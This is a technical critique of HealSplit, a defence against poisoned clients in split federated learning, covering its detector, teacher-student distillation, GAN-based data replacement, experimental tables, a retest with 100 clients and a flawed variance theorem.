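With the first meaning, the scores and gradients have no effect as long as each example's own cosine isn't zero. The last meaning is the most plausible, because Sun and colleagues use this kind of matrix to measure how strongly pairs of nodes influence each other, but it isn't the anomaly score that the detector computes. The worked example above used links of strength 1, which is closest to the last meaning but leaves out each example's influence on itself.

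Xie and Lyu presented HealSplit at AAAI, which published the paper in March 2026. Neither the paper's AAAI page nor the preprint links to code that would show which matrix they used or how they handled negative cosines. The preprint also gives no values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so anyone rebuilding the teacher would have to guess at several parts of it.

### Flags that may be wrong

The teacher learns to recognize poisoned samples from the detector's flags, so it also learns the detector's mistakes. If the detector missed sample 3 in the three-sample example, all three samples would count as clean. With the same cosines for "clean", the weights would be 1.21 for client 1 and 1.79 for client 2. Sample 3's weight in the client task would more than double, from 0.86 to 1.79, and the teacher would learn to classify it as clean.

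A neural network can sometimes overcome scattered errors in its training labels, because the correct labels of similar examples outweigh them. The teacher might therefore identify a poisoned example that the detector missed if the detector caught most others like it. This is less likely with a shared attack pattern, because a detector that misses one example of the pattern may well miss the rest for the same reason. The teacher would then be trained on a whole cluster of poisoned examples labelled as clean.

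## Whether the debiasing teacher works

The debiasing teacher affects the global model only indirectly. The server uses it to train the student model, uses the student to choose replacements for suspicious smashed data, and then trains its own layers on the resulting data. The label weights can help only if their effect carries through all these steps.

### A student with two teachers

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns, which carry more information than the teacher's top answer alone. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for an example are 4 for "poisoned" and 0 for "clean". These scores normally give probabilities of 98% and 2%. Dividing them by a "temperature" of 4 first gives 73% and 27%, which makes it easier for the student to learn that the teacher assigns some probability to "clean".

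HealSplit's student also learns from a plain teacher, which Xie and Lyu call the Vanilla Teacher. This is a four-layer network that learns only to tell clean examples from poisoned ones, without label weights. The student has the same design, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Stu} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_b + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{VS} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{IS}\bigr)$$

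$\mathcal{L}_a$ is the student's loss for recognising poison, and $\mathcal{L}_b$ is its loss for identifying the client. $\mathcal{L}_{VS}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the plain teacher's, and $\mathcal{L}_{IS}$ measures how far they are from the debiasing teacher's.

The weights $\mu$ and $\eta$ shift during training so that neither teacher dominates. Let $r$ be the plain teacher's distillation loss minus the debiasing teacher's, divided by the sum of the two (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). At each step,

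$$\mu_t = m\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\sigma(\kappa r)$$

and $\eta$ follows the same rule with $-r$ in place of $r$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ sets how strongly the weights react, and $m$ makes the change gradual. Suppose both weights are 0.5, $\mathcal{L}_{VS}$ is 3, $\mathcal{L}_{IS}$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 2 and $m$ is 0.9. The plain teacher's weight rises to 0.52 and the debiasing teacher's falls to 0.48. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would approach 0.73 and 0.27.

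The student gives more weight to whichever teacher it currently differs from more. This keeps both teachers involved, but the weighting doesn't depend on which one is correct. If wrong flags had made the debiasing teacher inaccurate and the student differed from it for that reason, that teacher's weight would increase.

The fake-news method of Li and colleagues also shifts the balance between its two teachers, but bases the shift on measured changes in the student's accuracy and bias. When they removed this rule, F1 on the Chinese data fell from 0.929 to 0.921 and the bias measure rose from 0.75 to 0.95. A server under attack can't measure bias, which may be why HealSplit uses the losses instead. However, Xie and Lyu did not test HealSplit's rule against fixed weights.

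### Replacing the flagged data

The server makes substitutes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which it trains on the smashed data that the detector left unflagged. The GAN's generator produces artificial smashed data, and its discriminator learns to tell this from the real data. The generator improves until the discriminator has trouble telling them apart. The GAN is trained on only the current round's data, so Xie and Lyu expect some of its output to be unsuitable. The server therefore uses a substitute only if it fits its label and the student classifies it with high confidence.

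Suppose a malicious client sends the smashed data of a 3 labelled as an 8, and the detector flags it. If the substitute keeps the client's label, the student should accept it only if it looks like the smashed data of an 8. The server then trains on a plausible, correctly labelled 8 instead of a mislabelled 3. Xie and Lyu don't specify which label a substitute gets, and the GAN they describe doesn't produce examples of a chosen class.

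It is also unclear how the student learns to recognise an 8. Neither its own loss nor the plain teacher's includes the class task. Going by the printed formulas, only the debiasing teacher could pass on this knowledge.

After the replacement, training continues as usual, with FedAvg combining both the client-side layers and the server-side ones. The correction changes the training data but not the aggregation rule, so a malicious client can still send the fed server any weights, and the fed server will average them in. In their later paper on TOFD, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that even after a server filters out poisoned smashed data, malicious client-side models can still contaminate training through aggregation.

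### Tests with two malicious clients

Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. Unless they state otherwise, ten clients, two of them malicious, trained an 18-layer image network for 100 epochs. They compared HealSplit with ten other methods, including FedAvg with no defence. DnC, one of the stronger methods, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which updates vary and looks for outliers along them. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST.

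| What attackers poison | FedAvg | DnC | HealSplit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.2 |
| Inputs | 10.1 | 80.6 | 96.9 |
| Weights | 44.7 | 82.2 | 96.0 |
| Smashed data | 96.9 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| Labels | 79.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| Inputs and smashed data | 9.2 | 76.3 | 93.9 |
| Labels and smashed data | 64.8 | 75.3 | 93.9 |

HealSplit lost almost nothing to any single attack and at most five points to a combined attack. Under label poisoning, the best competing method was Krum, at 83.0%. The attack on smashed data alone did not harm even FedAvg, so HealSplit's 96.8% under that attack does not show that it corrected anything.

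The result for poisoned weights is harder to understand. HealSplit cannot remove bad weights from the fed server's average, yet it kept accuracy at 96.0% when FedAvg fell to 44.7%. The server's layers may have adapted to the damaged client-side layers, but Xie and Lyu don't explain the result.

All these figures measure the accuracy of the final model. Xie and Lyu planted the attackers themselves, so they could have computed the aggregation bias with and without the teacher, but they do not report it.

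### Removing one teacher at a time

The most direct evidence for the debiasing teacher is an ablation in which Xie and Lyu removed parts of HealSplit and repeated the attack on inputs and smashed data. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent. The last row is their test without distillation, which presumably leaves the student with no teacher.

| Teachers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAM10000 |
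| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 93.9 | 84.1 | 53.9 | 72.3 |
| Debiasing teacher only | 91.0 | 80.6 | 51.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain teacher only | 87.3 | 75.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| Neither | 74.4 | 69.7 | 42.8 | 59.6 |

Removing the debiasing teacher lowered the model's performance by 6.5 to 9.1 percentage points, far more than the reported variation of at most 1.1 points. On every dataset, the model did better with only the debiasing teacher than with only the plain one, by 3.7 to 6.4 points.

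This is good evidence that the teacher as a whole helps, at least against this attack. But the two teachers differ in much more than the label weights. The debiasing teacher has the same structure as the server's part of the network, while the plain teacher has four layers. The debiasing teacher also learns to identify clients and classes. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Training to identify classes is an especially likely explanation if the student has no other way to learn what each class looks like.

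One could separate these explanations by keeping the debiasing teacher's size and three tasks but replacing every entry of the influence matrix with the same number. The label weights would be unnecessary if accuracy on MNIST stayed at 93.9%, and would account for the whole gain if it fell to 87.3%. Xie and Lyu did not run this test, but Xie and colleagues later ran a comparable one for TOFD, replacing class-specific thresholds with averages over all classes. Accuracy on evenly spread MNIST data fell from 85.8% to 83.7% or 80.5%, depending on which of two thresholds they replaced.

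Even if the weights improve accuracy, the benefit might come from the label counts that enter the influence matrix rather than from the cosines. A further test could check this by keeping the counts and setting all the cosines to the same value.

### What two attackers can show about a shared pattern

Xie and Lyu designed the teacher for malicious clients that attack in similar ways, but no experiment compares such clients with ones that attack differently. A label-poisoning experiment could make this comparison in two runs with the same number of false labels. In the first run, both malicious clients would shift every label by one. In the second, one client would shift its labels by one and the other by five. If the teacher works as intended, it should improve accuracy more in the first run.

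Even in this comparison, the difference would be small with only two attackers. Under plain averaging, two attackers who share a direction move the mean only 1.4 times as far as two whose deviations are unrelated. With 20 attackers, the factor is about 4.5.

The four works that Xie and Lyu cite for the premise don't fill this gap, because none is about federated learning. For the claim that malicious clients often use similar attack patterns, they cite a method for investigating cyberattacks from system logs and a paper on images altered to fool a classifier. For the claim that the resulting bias disrupts aggregation, they cite a paper on poisoning the examples in a language model's prompt and another on poisoning medical language models.

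Label flipping and the malware scenario of Mouri and colleagues show that it is reasonable to assume malicious clients share an attack pattern, but the citations don't establish how often real attackers do. A pattern shared by many clients also doesn't necessarily leave the kind of isolated cluster that HealSplit's detector looks for.

### More attackers, skewed data and an attacker who adapts

HealSplit still outperformed DnC and lost only a little accuracy when Xie and Lyu increased the number of clients or the proportion of attackers. It also outperformed DnC with two other image networks. Its accuracy stayed above 85% as they made the MNIST data more skewed. The HAM10000 images were already skewed. These tests make it less likely that HealSplit's success depended on one network or dataset, but they compare whole defences, so they don't isolate the teacher's effect either.

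In another test, the attacker knew how the detector worked and kept the anomaly scores of poisoned smashed data close to those of clean data. HealSplit's accuracy dropped noticeably, though HealSplit still did better than the strongest existing defences on several datasets. Xie and Lyu explain that the undetected poison then reaches the GAN and the student.

If the detector misses poison, no later step corrects the mistake. The GAN treats the missed poison as clean data and learns to imitate it, so when the server replaces the poison it detected with the GAN's output, the replacements may be poisoned too. Both teachers also pass the detector's mistake on to the student.

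The attacker in this test evaded only the detector. Xie and Lyu did not test an attacker who also tries to manipulate the teacher's cosines, so it is unknown whether the influence matrix makes HealSplit harder to attack or gives attackers another weakness to exploit.

### A retest with 100 clients

No independent group appears to have retested HealSplit by December 2026. The only retest was a comparison run for the TOFD paper. Two of TOFD's three authors, Yuhan Xie and Chen Lyu, also worked on HealSplit. They had a reason to want the newer method to do better, but they probably knew how to run the older one correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious throughout.

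| What attackers poison | HealSplit, 10 clients | HealSplit, 100 clients | HealSplit, 100 clients, skewed data | DnC, 100 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 96.9 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 11.5 |
| Weights | 96.0 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 91.0 |
| Smashed data | 96.8 | 93.6 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| Labels | 96.7 | 67.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Inputs and smashed data | 93.9 | 80.3 | 75.1 | 10.6 |
| Weights and smashed data | 92.4 | 88.2 | 81.2 | 91.3 |
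| Labels and smashed data | 93.9 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 76.5 |

HealSplit still did well against poisoned inputs or weights, but it barely helped against false labels. Plain averaging reached 60.0% with false labels, so HealSplit recovered only seven of the 36 points lost to the attack. Krum, which uses no teachers or generated data, reached 89.8%. When attackers also poisoned the smashed data, HealSplit was again less than seven points better than plain averaging.

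A likely cause is that the detector's graph contains no labels, so false labels can affect it only after training on them has changed the client's layers. This may also help explain why the original test had much better results. If ten clients shared MNIST's 60,000 training images, each had about 6,000, or 94 batches of 64. In the retest, each of 100 clients had about 600 images, or five batches of 128. If clients went through their data once per round in both tests, a malicious client's layers had far more opportunity to change in the original test before the server combined them. Nobody has tested this explanation. The number of epochs also differed, so the retest doesn't show which change made HealSplit less effective.

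The number of attackers also rose from two to 20 in the retest. If they all used the same label shift, the retest is closer than the original test to the situation Xie and Lyu designed the teacher for. HealSplit's poor results against false labels are therefore a bad sign for the teacher, although the detector may be at fault instead.

DnC's results changed even more. Against poisoned inputs, DnC fell from 80.6% to 11.5%, while the median rose from 46.4% to 88.9%. An operator may therefore learn little about one set-up from a ranking of defences in another.

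Xie and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients, using skewed data and an attack on both inputs and smashed data.

| Malicious clients | Median | HealSplit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 82.4 | 86.1 |
| 15% | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| 20% | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| 25% | 71.2 | 73.8 |

HealSplit beat the median every time, but by less than four points. In the original test of the same kind of attack, on evenly spread data, the median had reached only 11.5% and HealSplit 93.9%. Xie and colleagues also found that HealSplit detected a smaller share of the poisoned examples than TOFD, and the gap widened as the data became more skewed.

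### A theorem that fails when nobody attacks

Xie and Lyu also present a theorem on how much HealSplit reduces the differences between clients' gradients for the server's layers. They measure the difference by the average squared distance between the gradient from one client's data and the overall gradient. Let $V$ be this variance before the server replaces any data, $M$ the number of clean examples, $\hat{M}$ the number of poisoned ones and $\alpha$ the fraction of malicious clients. In the preprint, the variance after replacement is

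$$\hat{V} = \alpha^2\left(\frac{M}{M+\hat{M}}\right)^2 V$$

Suppose there are no malicious clients, so $\alpha$ and $\hat{M}$ are both zero. With no poison to replace, the variance should stay at $V$. The formula instead gives zero, which would mean that all the clients' gradients were identical, and that can't be right when honest clients hold different data.

The formula also implies implausibly large benefits in other cases. If every malicious client poisons all its data and all clients hold the same number of examples, the factor in front of $V$ becomes $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. This is at most 1/16, so HealSplit would always remove at least 93.75% of the variance.

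A closely related theorem by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FedImpro*, shows where the sensible part of the formula comes from. In their method, which has nothing to do with attacks, each client trains the later layers of its model on its own data and on artificial features drawn from a distribution that all clients share. With $N$ real examples and $\hat{N}$ artificial ones in total, the variance for those layers falls by the factor

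$$\left(\frac{N}{N+\hat{N}}\right)^2$$

The artificial features contribute the same expected gradient on every client, so only the part from real data differs between clients. If half the examples are artificial, each client's distance from the overall gradient halves, and the squared distance falls to a quarter. With no artificial examples, the distance doesn't change.

HealSplit's formula has the extra factor $\alpha^2$, where Xie and Lyu define $\alpha$ as the fraction of malicious clients. If $\alpha$ were the fraction of honest clients instead, the formula would pass the test with no attackers, because $\alpha$ would then be 1.

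Changing that definition would not be enough, because the theorem also requires the proportion of clean examples on each client to equal the proportion overall. If this has to hold for every client, the theorem doesn't cover ordinary attacks, where some clients are honest. An honest client has only clean examples, so the overall proportion would also have to be 100%, and no client could have poisoned examples. The condition makes sense for Tang and colleagues because they decide how many artificial examples each client uses, but in HealSplit the attackers decide how much to poison.

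Even a corrected theorem would be weak evidence for the debiasing teacher. The formula doesn't include the teacher, so it would be the same if the server chose substitutes in some other way. Low variance also doesn't imply low aggregation bias. If the GAN had learned to imitate undetected poison, its substitutes could make all the clients' gradients more alike and wrong in the same way.

### Computing cost and privacy

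To run HealSplit, the server has to build a graph, train a GAN, two teachers and a student, and invert a matrix with a row and a column for every example in the graph. Xie and colleagues criticise the method for its substantial computational overhead, which they attribute to generating data and inspecting every example. The matrix would have 3.6 billion entries if the graph held all 60,000 MNIST training images, but about 410,000 if it held one batch of 64 images from each of ten clients. The smaller graph needs much less computation, but it leaves the GAN fewer than 640 clean examples to learn from at a time. Xie and Lyu don't report the size of their graph or the running time.

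HealSplit uses only the smashed data and labels that clients already send in split federated learning, but it makes more use of them. The GAN learns to produce data like the clients' own, and the debiasing teacher learns to recognise which client an example came from. If either model leaked, it might reveal something about the clients' data. Xie and Lyu did not measure this risk.

Tang and colleagues avoid sending smashed data because they consider the risk of leaks too high. Their clients send only estimates of the mean and variance of their features, with added noise. This protects privacy better, but a server that receives only these summaries can't flag or replace individual poisoned examples.
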